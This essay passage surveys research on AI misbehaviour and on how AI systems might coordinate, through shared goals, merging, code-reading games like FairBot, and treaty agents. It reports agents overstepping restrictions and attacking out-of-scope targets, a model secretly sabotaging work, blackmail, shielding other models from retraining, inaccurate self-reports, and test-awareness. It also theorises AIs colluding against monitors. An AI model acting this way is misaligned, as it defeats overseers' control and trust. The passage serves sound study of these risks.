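OpenAI's models have done similar things. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but no page it could cite, so it posted its answer online and cited that.

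Pessimists see the beginnings of instrumental convergence here. In July 2026, Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* described an OpenAI model that broke its restrictions to complete assigned tasks, and called this "the most classic alignment failure of all". The comparison is fair, since the agent treats a rule as an obstacle to its goal. But the goal is the user's, and it ends when the list of lakes is complete. These agents behave like Gallow's milk AI, whose only goal is to deliver the milk as soon as possible. A much stronger version would probably do more harm while finishing a job, but it would have a reason to take lasting control only if somebody gave it a job without an end.

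How often models overstep depends heavily on their instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models in simulated security exercises would attack parties outside the task's scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs with GPT-5.5. Astra's rate fell substantially when the testers told it that anything they hadn't listed was out of scope. It had often recognised the limits in its reasoning and gone past them anyway, so it seems to have given vague limits too little weight rather than simply misunderstood them. The rise from one model to the next is bad news if it continues, but the effect of the clearer instruction suggests that Astra wasn't determined to attack.

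In ordinary use, such behaviour is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and found no long-term strategic deception. At a million responses a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 incidents daily. How serious they are depends on what the model can access.

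An AI can also do harm because it has the facts wrong. In one set of evaluations, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A more capable system would be better at noticing the mistake, but would do more damage if it didn't.

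### Consistent goals or random errors?

These cases are known because somebody went looking for bad behaviour or ran into it, so they can't show what share of a model's failures have a steady motive behind them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something like that share. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

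error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. One measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where the errors are pure scatter.

Suppose a model tries a programming task many times and its code passes the test 60% of the time. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the error, which is the average squared distance from a perfect score, is 0.4. The average score is 0.6, so bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 60% of the error, and this share is the model's incoherence. A model that failed every time would have an incoherence of 0, though it might just be bad at programming.

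Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more steps it took, the more of its error came from variance between samples. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones varied more but were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AIs will probably look like industrial accidents more often than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

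That is a reasonable guess about systems like the ones they tested, but it is more limited than it seems. A model can keep choosing the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam without wanting to spread false chemistry, so bias on a test doesn't show that a model has a goal. Scatter doesn't rule one out either. Opus 4.8's false grades almost disappeared when the researchers reversed the consequences, so a steady motive was behind them, however erratic the model may be in other work.

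A capable system can also reduce its variance by averaging several attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts. In the example above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and leave the bias unchanged, so incoherence would drop from 60% to 27%. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world often cannot undo an action and try again. But it could check its plan several times before acting. An AI that could conquer the world would already have had to overcome most of this incoherence, since one whose long projects fail at random is unlikely to succeed.

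The paper makes an exception for badly chosen training objectives. As models improve, they should learn their objective better and pursue it more consistently, so a model given the wrong objective should reliably pursue the wrong thing. In a small experiment on models trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve, larger models learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. This suggests that a much stronger system would cause accidents at first and later behave consistently, with good or bad results depending on its objective.

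### Do the arguments for doom make predictions?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which predicts disaster from superintelligence but nothing definite about current models. If a chatbot misbehaves, that confirms the theory, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. They compare suspecting a well-behaved AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and the AIs rarely, if ever, turn out to be plotting mass murder.

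They also argue against comparing training to evolution. Evolution could shape people only through the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like a human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. They expect developers to fix problems as they appear, because for a long time AIs will be able to resist control in some circumstances but not take over the world. Microsoft is in that position now, since it would be hard to shut down but can't conquer anyone.

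On a forum about AI risk, S.K. responded to the essay by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. The pessimists' theory therefore predicts that weak systems will mostly behave well. S.K. also thinks leading models probably know when someone is testing them. Barnett and colleagues maintain that the models' vices are human, but S.K. does not find this reassuring, because making AIs safe could then be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism.

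So good behaviour doesn't refute the theory, but it is still relevant evidence. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, complained in a December 2025 talk that some people revise their beliefs when models misbehave but not when they behave well. Suppose today's models had a 60% chance of behaving as well as they do if the pessimists' theory is true, and a 90% chance if the optimists' theory is true. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely should now give the pessimists' theory a 40% chance. Nobody knows the real percentages, which determine how much to revise. Some experts have changed their estimates much more. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming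 no further progress on alignment.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra before its release and, according to Transformer, found it so aware of being evaluated that the results were of limited use. In the consent experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of the 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so it did not behave better when it suspected a test, though the numbers are too small to settle much.

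The theory does make testable predictions, although Barnett and colleagues say it makes none. If training gives developers poor control over goals, unintended motives should keep turning up in new models, as they did in Astra. If persistence leads to rule-breaking, more capable agents should overstep more often unless developers prevent it, and the simulated attacks fit that prediction. The disappearance of blackmail from Anthropic's tests fits the optimists' expectation that developers can fix problems as they find them. Astra's poor work on safety research fits that expectation less well, because OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed it and staff caught it because their projects had stalled.

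None of this tests whether strange motives would lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that current methods produce AIs with alien motives, but denies that disaster follows from that alone. Image-recognition systems make mistakes no human would, such as taking a gorilla for a school bus after someone has subtly altered the picture. An AI that is odd in this way will do odd things in some situations, but those need not be the situations that matter, and the odd things need not include seizing power.

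Carlsmith says the old argument that any flaw in an AI's values is fatal applies to an AI that rules the universe and pursues those values without limit. Companies are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions and accept correction. He knows of no comparable argument that every flaw would stop an AI from accepting correction. But he thinks an AI that pursues a long-term result creatively and tenaciously has a reason to resist being switched off, which is a serious problem that somebody has to solve.

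### Amodei's middle position

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects the argument that AIs will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague point about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong.

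He most criticises the hidden assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's research on the characters that models adopt, and on their ability to report on their own workings, has convinced him that they are psychologically far more complex. He still thinks training could produce power-seeking, but not that this is inevitable.

The evidence fits this description rather well. The same family of models has blackmailed an engineer, shielded other models from retraining and, most of the time, done what people asked. The motive a model acts on seems to depend on the situation and on details of its training. That gives less reason to expect every copy of a model to share one hidden plan, but it doesn't make the models safe. A person can do something terrible without having a single goal in life, and one such act by a very powerful AI could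 be enough to cause a disaster.

One critic replied online that psychological complexity offers no lasting protection, because plans that involve gaining power often work better, whoever makes them. The critic argued that an AI that ignores such plans will be too weak for the hardest tasks, or somebody will build a stronger one that uses them. A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent, which may understand that taking over the world would raise the chance that the software gets written. But in the defender's view, training has shaped the agent to write code, not to maximise that chance, so it doesn't act on that understanding, just as a person can find an argument for world conquest logically sound and still not pursue it.

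The two disagree about how much of a very capable AI's success would come from trained habits, and how much from starting with a desired result and searching for any way to achieve it. People rely on both. Experts in most fields work largely from trained judgement, but nobody could have landed on the Moon without planning backwards from the goal.

Language models have come far by relying on habits, but companies want agents that can complete long projects, and training for that may favour searching for any means that works. OpenAI scrapped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly for this reason. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent on difficult tasks, but that it sometimes acted without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent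 model and one that stayed within its limits.

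## Why might AIs coordinate better than people?

People often miss deals that would help both sides because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Several writers think AIs could solve this commitment problem in ways that people can't.

Suppose two AIs both want the same 100 units of some resource. Fighting would destroy 40 of them, and each AI has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each would get 30 on average. An even split would give each 50, but an AI that disarms to honour the split could lose everything to one that only pretends to disarm. If both worry about this, they may fight anyway.

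The two AIs would have no such worry if they wanted the same thing from the start. If they didn't, they might merge into one AI, read each other's code before deciding, or build a third AI to enforce the deal.

### Copies that want the same thing

Developers can run thousands of copies of one model. If the model is a paperclip maximiser, its copies all have the same goal of making as many paperclips as possible. They don't care which copy controls the resources, so they have no reason to fight over them.

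Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied this idea to brain emulations, programs that would imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Copying a person would not guarantee this loyalty, so the group would have to check for it. Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* discusses the methods Shulman had in mind, which include exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the copy's software. Members might also agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their loyalties could change. Shulman later extended the argument to AI software in general. The abstract for his Oxford Martin School seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or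 artificial intelligence*, compares such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

Copying helps AIs coordinate only if each copy's goals don't refer to itself. Two copies of an AI that wants money for itself would be rivals. Copies also diverge as they have different experiences, and they can start out with opposing jobs. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, the two copies have reason to bargain against each other. Still, copying needs less new technology than the other routes to coordination, since companies already run many identical copies of a model.

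### Merging two AIs into one

AIs with different goals could become one AI. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds another, because managers and staff pursue their own interests at the owners' expense.

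Dai thought AIs could get the advantages of a merger without that lasting drawback. Two AIs would build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own and know. Each would need to check the new AI only once, while they were building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running.

One of the two AIs might still cheat by keeping its resources after the other has handed over its own. As a safeguard, Dai later suggested that they program the new AI to carry out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources. If only one does, the new AI acts exactly as that one would. Then neither loses anything by going first, provided the new AI works as designed.

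The weighted average causes a problem of its own. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a unit of the resource makes a tonne of either. The merged AI maximises

w × (tonnes of paperclips) + (1 − w) × (tonnes of staples)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 0.6, each unit adds 0.6 to the total when it goes into paperclips and 0.4 when it goes into staples. The merged AI therefore puts all 100 units into paperclips. The staple AI gets nothing, when it could have expected 30 from a fight, so it would never agree to this merger. If w is exactly 0.5, the merged AI is indifferent between all possible splits, but if staples then become 1% cheaper to make, it switches entirely to staples.

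A weighted sum works better when each extra tonne matters less than the last. If each AI cared about the square root of its tonnage, a merged AI with a weight of 0.6 on paperclips would put about 69 of every 100 units of resources into paperclips and 31 into staples. But the paperclip maximiser values every tonne equally, so it needs another arrangement. The two AIs could build the merged AI to always spend a fixed share, such as half, on each product, or to toss a coin and then serve only the winner's goal. To an AI that values every tonne equally, an even chance of 100 tonnes is as good as a certain 50. The toss has to come after both have handed over their resources, because otherwise the loser would do better to back out and fight.

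Merging doesn't settle how much each AI gets. Any division that gives each AI more than 30 units is better for both than fighting, so they could still argue over whether the paperclip AI should get 31 or 69. Dai presented merging as a replacement for courts and left bargaining as a separate problem.

In 2008 Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. Minds that couldn't merge might instead modify themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that they had all done so. This process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

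He came back to the idea in 2019 and drew two conclusions. If AIs can merge, they don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which weakens Hanson's hope that they would obey our laws. And an AI that lets people switch it off or change it would have trouble merging with one that doesn't, because the merger would let those people override the second AI's goals. Making an AI easy to correct may therefore make it worse at coordinating with other AIs, and so less competitive.

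### Programs that can read each other

AIs might be able to coordinate without merging if each could read the other's code before acting. Research on this idea mostly uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses a point. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0.

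Some people have argued that two players who think alike should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since whatever one decides, the other will decide too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". It remains controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without relying on this argument.

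In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had each player submit a program to play the game, and let each program read the other. His program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program makes the opponent's program defect, and then gets 0 at best. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once.

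Tennenholtz extended this to other games. Roughly, programs of this kind can make any outcome stable if it gives every player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself when the others tried to punish it. These outcomes can be lopsided. In the contest over 100 units, if starting the fight is the worst punishment available, a 31–69 split can be as stable as an even one.

Cooperation that depends on exact copying is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that defect against each other because one contains a comment the other lacks. A program could instead ignore the text and simulate the other program, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple program that cooperates with some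 small probability without simulating its opponent, and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations between two such programs ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy that choice. The drawback is that, one time in 20, the program cooperates with an opponent that always defects.

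### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

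Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let F be the claim that both programs cooperate.

1. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that if a proof of F exists, then F is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate.
2. Löb's theorem says that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if F is provable, then F is true", it can prove F itself.
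3. So a proof of F exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

To see why the second step holds, consider the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then F is true", and suppose it is provable. The system could then prove what the sentence says and also check that the sentence is provable, so it could prove F. By step 1, F would then be true. Therefore, if the sentence is provable, F is true. This is what the sentence says, so we have proved it, and F follows.

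This works only because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program both defect, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot, because by the same logic they find a proof of defection. When it meets a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates and loses a point. The paper settled this last case, previously an open question, with a computer-checked proof.

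FairBots can cooperate even if their code has different comments or is in different programming languages. However, FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against unconditional cooperators, getting 3 points while they get none.

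Real machines can't search through every possible proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* contains a version of Löb's theorem for searches limited to proofs of a maximum length, and programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Even those searches would take far too long to run. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what their programs would do, but didn't run them.

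Language models can read a short program's code and often predict whether it will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed names and comments that could give away a program's strategy, and 84% when they scrambled almost every name in the code. Stronger models have appeared since. But these were short programs in an ordinary programming language, and predicting what a trained neural network will do is much harder.

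### An agent to enforce the treaty

AIs that want to stay separate could build an agent whose only goal is to make them keep an agreement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton uses the term "value handshake" for building a successor AI that acts according to a treaty. In the contest over 100 units, each AI would keep half and give the agent enough weapons to defeat whichever AI broke the deal. If building and running the agent used up 10 units, each AI would end up with 45, well above the 30 it expects from fighting. If it used up 50, each would end up with 25, and they would do better to fight.

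*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, by Anni Leskelä, considers an arbitrator that examines AIs and reports whether they mean to keep their promises, but doesn't punish them. The expense is a serious worry, because the arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the AIs it judges and would have to grow as they improve. Nobody knows how much more capable it must be. Researchers have brains with many billions of neurons, yet they still mostly can't explain how the worm *C. elegans* works, even though they have mapped its 302 neurons. Leskelä thinks the expense might be temporary, because the AIs might not need the arbitrator once they had made their most valuable agreements.

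She also describes a less demanding arrangement that relies on chains of trust. One AI might trust a second because they share components, and the second might trust a third because they have a long history together. The first and third could then deal with each other through the second, though this seems to work only while the second has nothing to gain by lying.

Building an agent together is supposed to stop anyone from rigging it, but this works only if the builders are about equally skilled. A better engineer could hide a flaw that the other misses, whether in an enforcer or in a merged AI. In the example, a flaw that delivered everything to one side would raise its share from 50 units to 100. The other side would have to find every flaw, since missing one could be enough to let the cheating succeed. An AI that isn't sure it could do this might prefer to keep its weapons.

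### Can an AI show what it wants?

Early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AIs to have compact designs with written goals. Two such AIs could read each other's goals and merge by averaging them. Today's models have no written goals to copy into a merged AI, and Leskelä thinks superhuman systems may be "hacky and opaque", much like human brains. One critic compared expecting AIs to coordinate by reading each other's code to expecting people to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

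The AI may not know its goals either. Its description of them is just more output from the same network and may be wrong. Hägele and colleagues found that an AI's behaviour on long tasks can vary from one attempt to the next. An AI like that can't accurately promise what it will do, even if it is sincere.

One suggested way around this is to leave both networks as they are, have each score every possible outcome, and have the merged AI add the scores. This assumes that each network can give scores that reflect what it wants, and that both use the same scale. Without a shared scale, an AI that doubled all its scores would double its influence.

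Leskelä adds that people might be better than AIs at showing that they are honest. Humans share an evolutionary history and evolved to live in groups, while AIs from different developers may have little in common. This objection is strongest for AIs with very different designs. It is weaker for today's leading models, which have learned from much of the same human writing, and weaker still for copies of one model.

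Even perfectly readable code proves little if the AI is running something else. In the models of Tennenholtz and of Barasz and colleagues, each program receives the other's true code. A real AI could show one program and run another, or leave a hidden copy of itself on a distant server, set to start on a certain date. The usual answer is for each AI to rebuild itself from agreed code while the other watches, then transfer its resources to the new version. That shows what the new machine is running, but not what else the AI has left outside it. Leskelä points out that an AI could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself readable.

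Duclaux and colleagues considered games in which each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other player sees. They proved that if players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without code reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. The researchers compare such a player to an AI that recognises tests and behaves well only in them.

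An AI will often know some things about another AI, such as which company made it, but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. When the programs could see each other completely, every population the researchers tried ended up cooperating. When they could see each other only partially, more information generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where they knew very little. So AIs may be able to coordinate usefully to some extent without full transparency. The researchers worry that AIs checking other AIs might cooperate with the ones they are meant to catch. Their result suggests that developers could make this harder by limiting what the AIs can learn about one another.

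### Secrets and rival demands

AIs that could always keep their promises might still fight. Clifton points out that rational agents can fight a war that leaves both worse off because each has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. If each AI in the example has secret weapons and therefore thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 54 units from a fight, and no division of the 100 units can give both that much.

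They could solve this by revealing their strength, but that might also reveal a weakness. Clifton suggests that each AI could make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect each other, reporting back only what the originals need to reach a deal. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton say that earlier work on programs that read each other neglected private information. They study agents that can reveal a secret on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement, which might include a promise not to exploit the secret. Such agents always have a stable and efficient arrangement available.

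AIs might still fail to reach an agreement. If each AI commits in advance to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 units, without knowing what the other has done, both keep their word and fight. Being good at making binding commitments doesn't help here and may do harm, because it also makes threats more believable. Clifton suggests that AIs could agree on fallback procedures for resolving incompatible demands, though they would have to do so before making the demands.

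### Would better coordinators win out?

Hanson called it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. He said that even agents with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. Dai replied that evolution has tried only a small part of the range of possible minds, and that AI developers, or competition among AIs, will explore much more of it. He argued that some of those minds must be far better at coordinating than people. Because coordination is a big advantage, he said, developers will look for such minds, and AIs that coordinate well will tend to beat AIs that don't.

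He gave a similar answer to the objection that neural networks have no readable goals. As AIs improve themselves, they would have reason to adopt clearly stated goals, which would make them harder to manipulate and easier to merge. Those that didn't could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. He thinks AIs with simple goals, like the paperclip maximiser, would find all this easiest, which he considers bad news. Leskelä describes a similar scenario in which early AIs are poor at making believable commitments and later ones redesign themselves to be more transparent to gain more from trade.

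The argument is plausible, but one critic pointed out that evolution also rewards creatures that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some way of ensuring that it is mutual, as FairBot's is. This again raises the question of whether an AI can prove what code it is running, and competition can't produce a reliable proof if none is possible. A very good liar would also have an advantage, and nobody knows whether lying or detecting lies will become easier as AIs improve.

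Competition also takes time, and the dangerous period may come first. Clifton worries that AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can build treaty agents or examine each other's inner workings. An AI that stopped to redesign itself so that others could trust it might fall behind a rival that didn't.

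## How well do AI agents coordinate so far?

Merged AIs, treaty enforcers and programs that cooperate by proof are still mostly theoretical. But companies already run language models in groups, and researchers have tested such groups in games, on practical tasks and in simulated markets. In these tests, agents often cooperate when the rules reward it, but copies of the same model may withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it, and some groups have worked against the people they were supposed to serve.

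### Cooperation games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. In the cooperation games, which included the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, but the comparison is rough because repeated play encourages cooperation. The strongest models played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, so its overall rate depends on which opponents it faced.

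The last round shows more about a model's motives than earlier rounds, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. People cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth and last. Pessimists fear that an AI would likewise stop cooperating with people once it no longer needed their goodwill.

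Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations, while among Google's it rose from 8% to 57%. Training seems to matter most, so these trends are weak evidence of how a much stronger model would behave.

Prompts and rules also affect how well agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximise its own points, in four games where self-interest leaves everyone worse off. In a single round, the recent models all defected nearly every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The researchers then added rules that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a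 simulated competition in which models that earn more points become more common.

| Rule | All models mixed | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner for several rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners who see each other's record | 32% | not measured |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who asks | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

The agents wrote and voted on the contracts themselves, which is good evidence that self-interested AIs can use institutions. It also fits Dai's expectation that competition will favour AIs that coordinate well, though competition made things worse when no rule was added. But the researchers' software enforced every contract, so the experiment didn't test whether AIs can make binding commitments with nobody above them to enforce them, which is the hard part.

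Models may also cooperate because they believe the other player is like them, as Hofstadter's superrationality recommends. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100%. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60 and 80%. Some of them treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. On that assumption, with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the score passes two-thirds.

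GPT-5.4 mini ignored the similarity scores and always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80% and not at all above 90%. Some models responded even to scores that were random noise, so another player could exploit them by falsely claiming to be similar. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Copies of a stronger model might still cooperate based on their similarity, without reading each other's code, but that would depend on how the model reasons about its own copies.

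Access to each other's code has made less difference than the theory suggests. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, write programs to play repeated games. After each match, the agents could read the opponent's program and rewrite their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, they soon settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves and mostly didn't read its code. Agents told to deceive did not do substantially better than the others. In a simulated competition, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both. Repeated play already lets players punish defection, so proofs of cooperation could add little in these games.

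Larger groups also struggle to share a resource. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, five copies of a model share a fishing ground and must leave enough fish for the stock to recover. For example, if the stock doubles every month up to a limit of 100 tonnes, each copy can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, and that most of the others failed because they didn't work out the long-term consequences.

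*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. In one version, the fishery could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. They voiced ethical concerns throughout, so they may have failed because they were trained to be kind, and a misaligned superintelligence might not have that kindness.

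### Does more reasoning help?

Early experiments suggested that reasoning makes models selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a four-player public-goods game. Each player keeps its points or contributes them to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally. A player gets back only half of each point it contributes, so it always ends up with more by keeping its points, even though everyone's points double if all four contribute.

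GPT-4o contributed points to a shared pool in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so in 20. Making GPT-4o reason through 15 steps cut its rate to 33%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed 100% of the time and its reasoning version 2%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate only fell from 99% to 93% with reasoning. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

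Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a similar game with seven copies of a model over 15 rounds and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. Players could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens a round, people contributed 18.3 on average, Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7, and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, contributed 5.4. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama hardly punished anyone.

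More recent results are less simple. Tewolde and colleagues found that new models defect in one-round games whether or not they reason first. They suggest this may be because developers now train all models on reasoning written by other models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an extortionate one. Reasoning seems to make models better at identifying what a game rewards. If that is right, much stronger models would cooperate when they gained from it, as optimists expect, and stop when they no longer did.

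Current models don't reliably cooperate, even when they expect to keep interacting. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and told them each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. Under the earlier payoffs, a player who defects once gains a point and risks losing 2 points in each of roughly 100 further rounds, so defecting is foolish. Yet in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the agents remembered more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, but 21% of the time when it could see the last 80. An occasional defection provoked retaliation, which stayed in the record and led to more.

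Turning off written reasoning often softened the decline. But training a small model on examples of reasoning about the future raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. These models were far weaker than today's best, and a superintelligence should at least do the arithmetic correctly.

### Do teams beat one agent?

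A team of AI agents can do better than a single agent when its members attempt the same task independently and vote. If each of five agents is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. But copies of a model tend to share its mistakes, and voting does not remove those. When each agent's output becomes the next one's input, mistakes build up, so a chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 60% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also distinguishes between voting and chained work, and says it remains unclear when a team beats one strong model with good tools.

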